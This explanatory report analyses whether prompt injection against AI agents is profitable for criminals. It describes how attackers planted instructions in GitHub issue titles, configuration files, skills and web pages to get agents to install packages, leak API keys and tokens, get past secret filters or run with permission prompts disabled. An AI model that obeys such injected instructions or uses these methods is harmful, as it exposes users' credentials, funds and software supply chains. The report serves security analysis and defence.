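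An attack with more stages isn't necessarily more profitable. The only case in the collection that ended in a transfer of funds was Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to hand over $47,000 in an attack with only three stages. Freysa was a public game in which players paid for the chance to persuade the agent. ForcedLeak counts as a four-stage attack because its instructions waited in the customer database, but that delay would have been a drawback for a thief.

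The fifth stage probably matters most for a long-running campaign, because an attacker who can send new instructions to a hijacked agent can reuse it for a different purpose or rent it out, as criminals did with infected computers. Only two of the 36 attacks achieved this through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot. The altered memories in AgentCorruption, which came later, had the same effect, but the researchers planted them with stolen cloud credentials. Lateral movement, in which an attack spreads to other systems, is more common and occurred in 8 of the 21 latest cases. Brodt and colleagues point out that it allows one successful injection to compromise many systems, much as pooled credentials do.

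### How many of these agents there are

Microsoft told investors in July 2025 that customers had created 3 million agents with Copilot Studio and SharePoint, its document-sharing service, in the previous 12 months. Salesforce reported in December 2025 that it had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, over 9,500 of them paid. Both numbers have probably grown a lot since, but neither measures how many agents in use are triggered by events. Many SharePoint agents only answer employees' questions about a set of documents, some agents never get past a trial, and one Agentforce deal can cover a single agent or a whole call center.

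The totals also don't show how many agents act without approval. Salesforce reported in February 2025 that the agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 conversations and referred only 2% to a person. Most of the rest were presumably questions that the agent could answer from published instructions, which takes far less authority than issuing refunds unsupervised. Companies may keep a person in charge of refunds while letting an agent look up customer records and write replies by itself. That would limit fraud, but the attack on the Copilot Studio agent needed only a lookup and a reply.

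Zenity measured the targets more directly. Its research identified more than 3,000 deployed Copilot Studio agents at risk of leaking their internal tools, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce. That is about one for every 1,000 agents in Microsoft's total. The true proportion could be higher because an outsider is unlikely to find every exposed agent, though some exposed agents may have no tools worth misusing.

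Even if each of the 3,000 belonged to a different organisation, a criminal would have to succeed against 23% of them to match the 700 organisations in the Drift thefts. At a success rate of 1%, the criminal would reach 30 organisations. Whether that was worth the effort would depend on what their agents could look up and how many of the stolen records contained a working password.

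## Coding agents that can reach repository secrets

Coding agents encounter passwords and keys more routinely than support agents, which may come across a password that a customer pasted into a ticket. Programmers use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to read a project's files, change them and run commands to check that the result works. The project's programs need these secrets to run, so the agent can usually read them too.

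### Secrets on a laptop and in an automated build

A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can open whatever the developer can. That often includes environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to each program it starts. Developers use them to give a program its database password without writing it into the code. The agent may also be able to read cloud keys, which let the holder rent servers at the company's expense and read its stored data. Other secrets it may reach include tokens for publishing software and the signing keys that mark a program as coming from its real maker. These secrets can leak even without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the variables on the PC instead and leaked live passwords.

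Many projects also run coding agents on GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code. A GitHub workflow is a list of steps that starts automatically on a temporary computer when something happens in the project, such as a user reporting a bug (an issue) or proposing a code change (a pull request). Workflows test and build the code and publish new versions, and GitHub gives them the secrets they need. An agent that a maintainer adds to sort issues or review pull requests is event-triggered, like the agents that answer customers' email.

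A developer's laptop usually holds more secrets than a workflow, but the attacker has to get text to the agent while the developer may be watching. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to plant instructions in a project's rules file and wait for a developer to download and open the project. A workflow is easier to reach, because anyone with a GitHub account can often start one by opening an issue. GitHub limits the damage by withholding stored secrets by default when an outsider's pull request starts a workflow, and by making each run's access token expire when the run ends. But a maintainer who wants an agent to review outsiders' work has a reason to choose a different trigger, which supplies the secrets.

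A publishing token can be far more valuable to a thief than a project's other secrets. JavaScript developers download shared code, in units called packages, from a public registry called npm. The registry accepts the token as proof that a new version comes from the package's maintainer, so a thief who has it can upload a tampered version under the trusted name. Everyone who then installs or updates the package gets the thief's code, as does anyone whose software depends on it. Many projects accept small updates automatically, and a package can contain a script that runs as soon as somebody installs it.

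### Twenty million users and 34,000 workflows

Coding agents have spread faster than online banking did. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports that Codex grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million in early June, around 20% of whom were not developers. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports 20 million users by late August, although that total appears to include ChatGPT Work, an office agent. Claude Code had more than four times as many users as Codex in the first quarter. Its annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $14 billion in June, before its growth slowed sharply in July. Cline, a smaller company that makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, counts 11 million users.

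The number of agents that a stranger can reach directly is much smaller. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 public workflow files that referred to Claude Code's official GitHub tool, 2,200 to Codex's and 1,600 to Gemini CLI's. Codex had 20 million weekly users but appeared in fewer than a tenth as many public workflows as Claude Code. For an attacker who plans to open issues and pull requests, these roughly 34,000 files are a better measure of the number of potential targets than user counts are, though some of the workflows accept requests only from trusted people.

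### How someone tampered with Cline

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a Claude agent to sort the issues that users opened on GitHub. The workflow inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* how an attacker could use this setup to obtain Cline's publishing tokens.

The first step was an issue title containing an instruction for the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of the Cline repository. The package had an installation script, which ran the attacker's code before the agent could inspect it. This worked every time Khan tried it in his own copy of the project.

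The workflow that ran the agent did not have the publishing tokens, but it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's code could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. When the nightly workflow loaded the altered files, the attacker's code would run with access to the tokens for npm and two stores for code-editor extensions. The attacker could use those tokens to publish ordinary releases of Cline as well as test versions.

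| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then tries three more times to reach the company |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests somebody has altered the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| February 10 | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold Cline tokens that still work |
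| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the tokens |
| February 17 | Somebody publishes a tampered version, Cline CLI 2.3.0, on npm |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that its staff checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed token.

The tampered version was available for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Its only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security firm, rated the overall impact as low, partly because the script did not start the background program OpenClaw needs to run (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users,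 were unaffected.

Nobody has explained why the attacker used such valuable access to install a harmless program. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the culprit was a bug hunter who found Khan's test exploit in public before Khan had published his findings, and who used it on Cline's agent. Khan more cautiously calls the agent the most obvious route. The danger was already public, since the security firm Aikido had described the same kind of misconfiguration on December 4, 2025, 17 days before Cline introduced it.

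The Cline incident shows that prompt injection can lead to a tampered release of a widely used product outside a laboratory. But it was a single incident, and there is no sign that the attacker made any money. If a thief had obtained a login or cryptocurrency wallet worth $200 from one download in 100, those eight hours would have brought in $8,000.

Cline has since changed how it publishes on npm. An automated system had published its earlier releases, each with a signed record of where the package was built. StepSecurity found that somebody had published version 2.3.0 by hand, without that record. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that a long-lived token let the attacker bypass the automated system. If a project turns off publishing by token altogether, an attacker has no such token to steal.

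### Nx, where the agent was the attacker's tool

In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The installation script searched victims' computers for keys and tokens. It also checked for coding agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It started any it found with their permission prompts turned off and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it collected to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

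The Nx attackers already had malware running on the victim's computer when they used the coding agent, which sets the attack apart from Cline, though people often cite the two together as attacks on coding agents. Using the agent meant the attackers didn't have to write a thorough search program, and a coding agent that reads many files attracts little suspicion. But the agent sometimes refused, and the malware could take several kinds of token without it.

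The Nx attackers had also got in through a GitHub title, though without using AI. One of the project's workflows inserted pull request titles into a shell command, so code in a title would run. Passing the title to the command as plain data fixes this completely. Cline's workflow had a similar flaw involving a language model, for which no complete fix exists. The safest repair was to take away the agent's tools or remove the agent, as Cline did.

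### The Johns Hopkins tests

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported that he and researchers at Johns Hopkins University had stolen credentials through three companies' coding agents on GitHub. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's account.

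| Product | Where the instructions were | What the agent leaked | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Rated it critical, blocked one command, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Gemini API key | Added warnings to the prompt, paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Called it a known architectural limitation, paid $500 |

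An API key lets a program use a company's AI models at the key owner's expense. The agents posted the stolen keys in comments or added them to proposed code changes, so the attacker could collect them from GitHub without running a server. The Copilot attack worked only if a maintainer assigned the issue to the agent, but the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub doesn't display hidden comments. Copilot also had a filter that removed secrets from the agent's commands, a scanner that looked for tokens in its output, and a firewall. The researchers got past all three, and they evaded the scanner by encoding the tokens.

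The fixes were narrow. Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information as the one Anthropic blocked, and that Google's agent kept the same tools. Anthropic said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

The Johns Hopkins group then built a program to find such flaws automatically (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Comment and Control*). It traces how an outsider's text reaches the agent, tests what the agent can do and rewrites the attack until it works. The group ran it on copies of workflows from active public repositories, with fake secrets. Of 112,568 workflows, it could hijack 4,174, or about one in 27, including some from popular projects such as Streamlit and Langflow. On n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, it could hijack only eight of 9,154 public templates.

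### Current success rates

In older tests, attacks on coding agents had very high success rates. In AIShellJack, a 2025 test that planted instructions in rules files, coding assistants ran malicious commands up to 84% of the time. Isbarov and colleagues tested newer models by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. They placed some instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, and others in a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start to learn how the maintainers want it to work. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request. If the workflow then loads the outsider's version of the project for review, the agent treats the file as if the maintainers had written it.

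| Model | Successful attacks through pull request or issue text | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
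| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Across all the models, 4 of 30 attacks through ordinary text succeeded, compared with 14 of 18 through a configuration file. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted every attack, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. These results suggest that an attacker who reuses the same text against a current model would rarely succeed.

The true rate could still be well above zero, because the researchers ran each attack only five times, and five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%. More importantly, they did not keep rewriting attacks that failed. Fendley and colleagues used a program that did, and in a separate comparison it succeeded against all nine combinations of agent and model, after an average of between two and six attempts. Most of those models were older, but the program also used an issue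 comment to hijack a workflow that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though the simpler attacks through ordinary text had all failed against Sonnet 4.5.

A criminal could rewrite attacks in the same way, because the workflow files of public projects are public. Like Khan, the criminal can copy the project, practise in private and open an issue on the real project only once the attack works. An attacker who emails a company's support agent usually can't do this, because the agent's instructions and tools are hidden.

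Maintainers can stop many attacks without a better model. Isbarov and colleagues tested several defenses against nine attacks. A one-line change that stops GitHub's standard download step from leaving its access token on disk blocked three attacks without making the agent less useful. When they also restricted the agent's tools and removed configuration files from the outsider's version, only two attacks still worked, and the agent could do four of its five legitimate tasks. One of those attacks got the agent to approve flawed code, and the other increased the project's AI bill. Refusing to run the agent for strangers blocked all nine attacks, but an open-source project may have added the agent specifically to deal with strangers.

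Removing an agent's tools also fails to protect a workflow if a later step uses the agent's output without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted workflow components, describes cases in which an attacker who controls the agent's output can influence a script that uses it.

### What stolen keys are worth

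A criminal can use a stolen cloud key to mine cryptocurrency on servers the victim pays for, or copy the victim's data for extortion. A stolen key to an AI service is simpler to use, because the thief can run a model at the owner's expense or sell access.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security firm Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. On one, a seller offered MONST3R-AI, a program that searches other people's systems for weaknesses. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but Bitsight could not verify this. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically to power such tools.

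Resale prices are low. A reseller called CloseRouter offered access to GLM, a Chinese model, for $0.053 per million input tokens, when the official price was $1.12. Its access may not come from stolen keys, but a thief selling access would have to compete with such prices. At that discount, a thief who sold $1,000 worth of usage before the key's owner noticed would make about $47. Pogorelec also reports that skilled criminals are turning to models they can download and run on rented servers, where no provider can ban them, which should reduce demand for stolen keys.

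Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% on the forums over the period. The figure combines all three subjects, so it does not show how much of the increase concerned injection, and some of the interest was probably in using agents to commit crimes. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, though police action and moves to private channels may explain part of the drop.

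### Whether injection already pays here

Public workflows avoid several of the problems that made office assistants unattractive to thieves. A key is short enough to fit in a comment, and the agent reads the attacker's text within minutes. Preparing an attack is also cheap and quick. Fendley and colleagues' program ran workflows to see what their agents could do, at an average of 62 cents in AI costs and eight minutes per workflow. It then tried to build working attacks, and 90% of those attempts finished within an hour.

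If a thief had stolen an AI key worth $47 from each of the 4,174 hijackable workflows, the total would have been about $196,000. That would probably cover the cost of the attacks, but the figure is optimistic. Many of the workflows share a few components, so one repair can secure hundreds of them, and thousands of strange issues on public pages would soon attract attention. Larger profits would have to come from the few projects where the agent can reach a publishing token, as Cline's could in two steps.

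Even tampering with very popular packages may earn little. In September 2025 attackers used a phishing email to a maintainer to take over several of the most widely used npm packages. They added code that redirected cryptocurrency payments, but seem to have earned very little before maintainers removed it.

The main objection to the idea that prompt injection is already profitable is that criminals can steal developers' secrets with malicious packages, which work whether or not a model follows injected instructions. In the FakeGit campaign, criminals set up about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub repositories to spread malware, according to Pogorelec. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons for AI agents, so these criminals were already trying to profit from the popularity of agents by fooling the people who install them. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, used the publishing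 tokens it stole to infect more packages without any prompt injection.

With prompt injection, though, an attacker can choose a well-protected project and ask its agent to install a malicious package, as Khan demonstrated. For now, injection is therefore more useful for getting into particular projects than for replacing the malicious packages that criminals already spread in bulk.

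## Personal agents and AI browsers that hold a user's logins

People also use agents for personal tasks and give them access to email, chat, calendars and sometimes cryptocurrency wallets. Some of these agents run on the user's own computer and store the credentials for each account in files on it. Others work inside a web browser, on sites where the user has already logged in.

OpenClaw, the agent that somebody added to the tampered release of Cline, runs on the user's computer. The user sends it requests through a chat app such as Telegram or Signal. OpenClaw passes them to a language model the user has chosen, such as Claude or DeepSeek, and carries out the commands the model returns. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, still stored passwords and keys unencrypted.

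OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in agent, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds one to Google's browser. Browser agents don't need the user's passwords, because they work in a browser where the user is already logged in. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use only the accounts that are logged in, and only while the agent is working, whereas keys copied from OpenClaw's files work until the owner replaces them.

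### How quickly criminals found OpenClaw

Users give OpenClaw new abilities by installing skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes programs. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, notes that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there.

The table combines OpenClaw's release history, dates from Antiy, and skill counts from Firmis Labs (2026) and *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security firm Koi's original report on the malicious skills. The date of the infostealer theft comes from VPNCentral's *Infostealer Malware Targets OpenClaw AI Secrets First Time* (2026).

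| Date | Growth of OpenClaw | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | First release, as Warelay | |
| January 2, 2026 | Renamed Clawdbot | |
| January 27 | Renamed Moltbot | First known malicious skill |
| January 31 | Renamed OpenClaw the day before | Seven attackers publish 386 malicious skills |
| February 1 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Koi reports 341 malicious skills |
| February 5 | 3,498 skills after removals | Antiy counts 1,184 malicious packages to date |
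| February 13 | | An infostealer takes a user's OpenClaw files |
| February 16 | Over 10,700 skills | Koi's count reaches 824 |
| March 2 | 247,000 stars on GitHub | |
| March 27 | 40,059 skills | |

The first malicious skill appeared 64 days after OpenClaw's first release, and only days after interest surged in late January. The mass upload came four days later. By comparison, the banking trojan Zeus surfaced about two and a half years after a quarter of American adults had begun to bank online.

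There seems to be no public count of OpenClaw's users. Its 247,000 GitHub stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than installations, and it reached that number a month after the attack began. Still, criminals clearly targeted OpenClaw before it was as widely used as online banking.

In one respect, OpenClaw is a better test than online banking of whether adoption attracts attackers. Online banking spread at the same time as broadband and malware kits, so the effect of adoption is hard to isolate. In January 2026, criminals already had their malware and methods, and the new factor was a popular agent with an open marketplace.

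Antiy traced the 1,184 packages to 12 accounts, two of which had published 90% of the packages. Its total is much higher than Koi's total from four days earlier, partly because Antiy examined everything that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including skills the marketplace had since removed.

### What the malicious skills did

Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. Each came with professional-looking documentation that listed "prerequisites" the user supposedly had to install first. On Windows this was a password-protected file, because antivirus scanners cannot look inside one. On a Mac it was a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer when pasted into Terminal. Criminals had used the same trick and malware against Mac owners in 2025, before OpenClaw existed.

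The skills' names suggest who the attackers were targeting. Koi counted 111 that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 34 that posed as trading bots for Polymarket, a betting site. Another 29 had names that were likely typos of "clawhub".

Atomic Stealer rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the campaign can't have cost much. One account's 60 skills, which were still available when Antiy published its report, had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. If one download in 100 led to an infection, the attackers would have infected about 143 computers, at a cost of about $7 each even at the higher rent. The money stolen from a single cryptocurrency wallet could cover a month's rent. The download count may include researchers and automated scanners, though, and neither company reports what the thieves earned.

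Koi and Antiy describe the fake prerequisites as a way to deceive the owner, but Unit 42 describes them as instructions to the agent, which could run the command itself. Both could be true, since the owner and the agent read the same file and OpenClaw can use the Terminal. None of the three gives a figure for how often the agent did the installing.

Either way, the attackers used ordinary malware for the theft. Malware takes everything on the computer, including the agent's keys, and it works whichever model the owner has chosen. An OpenClaw agent that held keys to mail and wallets and read messages from strangers was also a very attractive target for prompt injection, but attackers would have had to write text that worked on Claude, DeepSeek and several other models. In terms of O'Donnell's model, malware gangs could switch to OpenClaw users with almost no extra work, whereas switching to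 injection would have meant building something new. The short lag therefore shows how fast criminals pick up new bait for tools they already have. It is much weaker evidence of how soon they would develop attacks that depend on an agent obeying injected instructions.

A few of the skills did target the agent's own access. Koi found one, disguised as a weather tool, that copied the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for AI services and sent it to the attacker.

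That skill was on ClawHub by February 1, almost two weeks before the February 13 theft that VPNCentral calls the first by an infostealer. Hudson Rock, the security company that discovered the theft, reports that the malware had no special component for OpenClaw and collected its files along with others that looked likely to contain secrets. Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a version of Vidar, an infostealer on sale since 2018. The 81 days between OpenClaw's release and this theft therefore don't measure how long criminals took to respond, because the malware's users may never have heard of OpenClaw.

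The stolen data was still valuable because it included a token for connecting to the agent, a private key that identified the victim's device, and the agent's memory files, which probably held daily logs and private messages. The thief could have used the token to control the agent remotely only if the agent was reachable from the internet. Hudson Rock expects infostealer developers to add components for reading such files, as they have for Chrome and Telegram.

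### Two skills that used the agent's authority

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning new skills with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products. Unit 42 looked at the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available. Two followed the original campaign's pattern but used a new server and a different Mac infostealer. A third had 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to examine.

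The other two made money by using the agent's own abilities. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. It used no malware, and its answers looked like ordinary advice.

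The second, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token. The operator would buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share, and could sell once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a novel use of a network of agents for a pump-and-dump scheme, but doesn't report how many agents joined or how much the operator made.

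These skills are closer to prompt injection than the fake prerequisites were, because the attack depended entirely on the agent following the instructions. But the model was less likely to treat those instructions as suspicious than a hidden line in an email, because the owner had installed the skill and wanted the agent to follow it.

### A skill that changed after installation

The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on an experiment by AIR, a security firm, that tested this kind of trust on a large scale. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage and described it as a way to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool. It got the skill into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, so that the skill looked as popular as the collection. It also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.

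The skill contained nothing harmful. It told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address belonging to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation. One scanner's report, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated the skill safe on April 23 and described AIR's site as the vendor's own. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a thief's script could have read the user's files.

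AIR says that about 26,000 agents responded, some of them on company accounts. The skill's marketplace listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs, which makes that scale plausible. But if both figures are right, the agent ran the script after almost every install, which seems high for a skill that many people would have tried once or not at all. Install counts are also unreliable. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* reports that Orca Security researchers found they could inflate the counts on a marketplace for coding agents' skills without logging in. AIR also had an interest in reporting a striking number because it was launching its own vetted marketplace.

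The method is better supported than the number. The scanners examine the files that a publisher submits, but the agent later acts on a page that the publisher can rewrite. Security firm Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and criminals had already been submitting clean skills and hosting the malware elsewhere.

An attacker usually gets only one chance with an injection sent by email, but can keep changing a page that a skill links to. The attacker can wait until thousands of people have installed the skill, then deliver new instructions whenever an agent follows the link. The page resembles a Zeus configuration file in this respect, although AIR's page could affect only agents that went back to it.

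### ESET's count of malicious skills

ESET (2026) scanned skills from several popular collections between March and May. Its report, which came out in July, gives figures for the beginning and end of that period:

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | around 10,000 | over 25,000 |
| Malicious | about 600 | over 3,000 |

The number of malicious skills rose fivefold, but their share fell from about 1% to a third of 1% because the total rose fifteenfold. In Koi's figures for ClawHub, the share also fell in February, from 12% to under 8% in about two weeks. A user who picked a skill at random would have been less likely to get a malicious one. That may not matter much to criminals, who can use advertisements and misleading names to get people to install their skills.

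ESET's malicious category also includes both skills that endanger the person who installs them and skills for attacking someone else, such as a set that uses the hacking tool Mimikatz to steal passwords from company networks. Part of the rise to 3,000 therefore reflects criminals using agents rather than attacking them.

Malicious skills are difficult to filter out because honest ones behave in similar ways. Of the skills ESET selected for closer analysis, 84% ran commands by themselves and 31% downloaded other tools, but legitimate skills often have to do these things too. ESET also worries about a skill that lets agents buy things on Amazon and Shopify, because a malicious update could redirect the goods.

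### Browsers that leaked a password during a game

The security firm LayerX tested six browser agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each agent to win the game. After the agent learned that wrong answers were correct there, a later step sent it to copy text from a GitHub repository where the user was logged in. The text was a set of login credentials. All six copied the credentials and handed them over as part of the game.

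LayerX had put the credentials in a plain text file for the test, so there was certain to be something to steal. A criminal would have to get the user to bring the agent to the puzzle, and would also need to know an address where the agent could find a secret. Repository addresses differ from one victim to the next, so a webmail inbox, which has the same address for everyone, would suit a mass campaign better.

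LayerX's results became public in June 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*), but they mostly describe older software. LayerX had told Perplexity about the flaw on October 20, 2025, OpenAI and the three smaller companies ten days later, and Anthropic in January 2026. OpenAI fixed the flaw. Anthropic tried to, but LayerX says the patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never replied.

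LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads anything from a logged-in account. That would probably have stopped this attack. But reading those accounts is much of what people want a browser agent for, and someone who sees the question ten times a day may stop reading it.

### Claude for Chrome and the forged click

In late April 2026, LayerX found a flaw, which it called ClaudeBleed, that let any other extension in the same browser send instructions to Claude for Chrome. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of those have Claude read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

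The security firm Manifold then found that another extension could still start these tasks, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. Claude for Chrome starts a task when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, but it doesn't check that a person made the click. Any extension that can run a script on that site can fake the click. The extension doesn't need permission to read Gmail, because Claude reads the email for it.

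By default, the user has to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs silently, and the rating rises to 9.6. Manifold demonstrated that a forged click starts the task, but not that an attacker could get the user's mail this way. Anthropic's change in May also removed much of the danger, because attackers can no longer write the instructions.

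Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News examined the July 7 version, eight releases later, and found the same code. The flaw was still unpatched on July 14. Manifold proposed a one-line fix that rejects clicks made by a script.

Claude for Chrome had over 3 million users, according to the Chrome Web Store figure in VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. There seems to be no comparable public figure for Atlas or Comet. The VPNCentral article is about an earlier flaw, since fixed, that let any website send the agent instructions without a click.

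The attacks on browser agents described here were all researchers' demonstrations, whereas criminals flooded ClawHub with malware even though OpenClaw probably had fewer than three million users at the time. The difference may have more to do with how open the platforms are than with how many users they have, as it did with Android and the iPhone. Criminals could publish malware on ClawHub, but an attack on Claude for Chrome through a rogue extension only works if people first install that extension.

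The people who install the rogue extension must also have Claude's. Chrome has roughly 3 billion users, and about one in 1,000 has Claude's extension. A rogue extension with 100,000 users chosen at random would therefore reach about 100 of them. If one in 20 of those had turned off approval, the attacker could silently start a task in five people's browsers. An extension that posed as a useful addition to Claude would reach far more, because nearly everyone who installed it would have Claude's extension.

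## Payment protocols that let agents spend money

A browser agent logged in to an online shop can usually pay with its user's saved card. An attacker who hijacked the agent could order anything the shop sells, up to the card's limit. Since 2025, Google, OpenAI, the card networks and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase have introduced payment protocols for agents, which are rules for the messages that agents, shops and banks exchange during a purchase. Most of these protocols are meant to give the agent much less authority than a saved card does.

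### One purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026, and has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. AP2 uses mandates, signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The shop receives a checkout mandate covering the purchase, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate covering the payment. According to UCP (2026), the documentation of a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects funds.

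The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy them for no more than $200 as soon as they go on sale, and then leaves for work. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the steps:

1. The agent drafts both mandates with her conditions. They are "open" mandates, because there is no order yet.
2. A screen called the trusted surface shows her the conditions. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them.
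3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs a record of the order.
4. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate. This contains a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds her card details. The provider checks the payment against her conditions and issues a token, which stands in for the card number.
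6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the order meets her conditions.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges the card. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts, and the money reaches the shop's bank later, as with any card payment.

If the user stays to approve the finished order herself, she signs the closed mandates directly and the open ones are unnecessary.

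| Condition | Mandate that contains it | In the sneaker example |
|---|---|---|
| Item and quantity | Checkout | One pair, women's size 9 |
| Merchant | Both | One named shop |
| Price | Payment | No more than $200 |
| Time | Both | Expires one hour after signing |

A payment mandate can also specify which card to use, a range of dates, how often the agent may pay and a total budget.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It bars language models from operating the trusted surface and requires ordinary software to carry out every check. A prompt injection might change what the agent tries to buy, but it can't make the credential provider ignore the $200 limit.

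But the limits depend on the conditions the user signs, and the agent drafts those. A hijacked agent could ask for a higher limit or an extra shop, and the user might approve it without reading. Some requests are also hard to turn into conditions. AP2's documentation gives the example of two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000, but the standard condition for items is a list of product numbers, not descriptions such as "near the stage". A shop that is unsure can require the user to come back and confirm.

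None of the standard conditions covers the delivery address, so an agent could buy the right sneakers from the right shop and have them sent to a thief. Developers can add new conditions to prevent this, and a shop may refuse to ship to an unfamiliar address.

### How the other protocols differ

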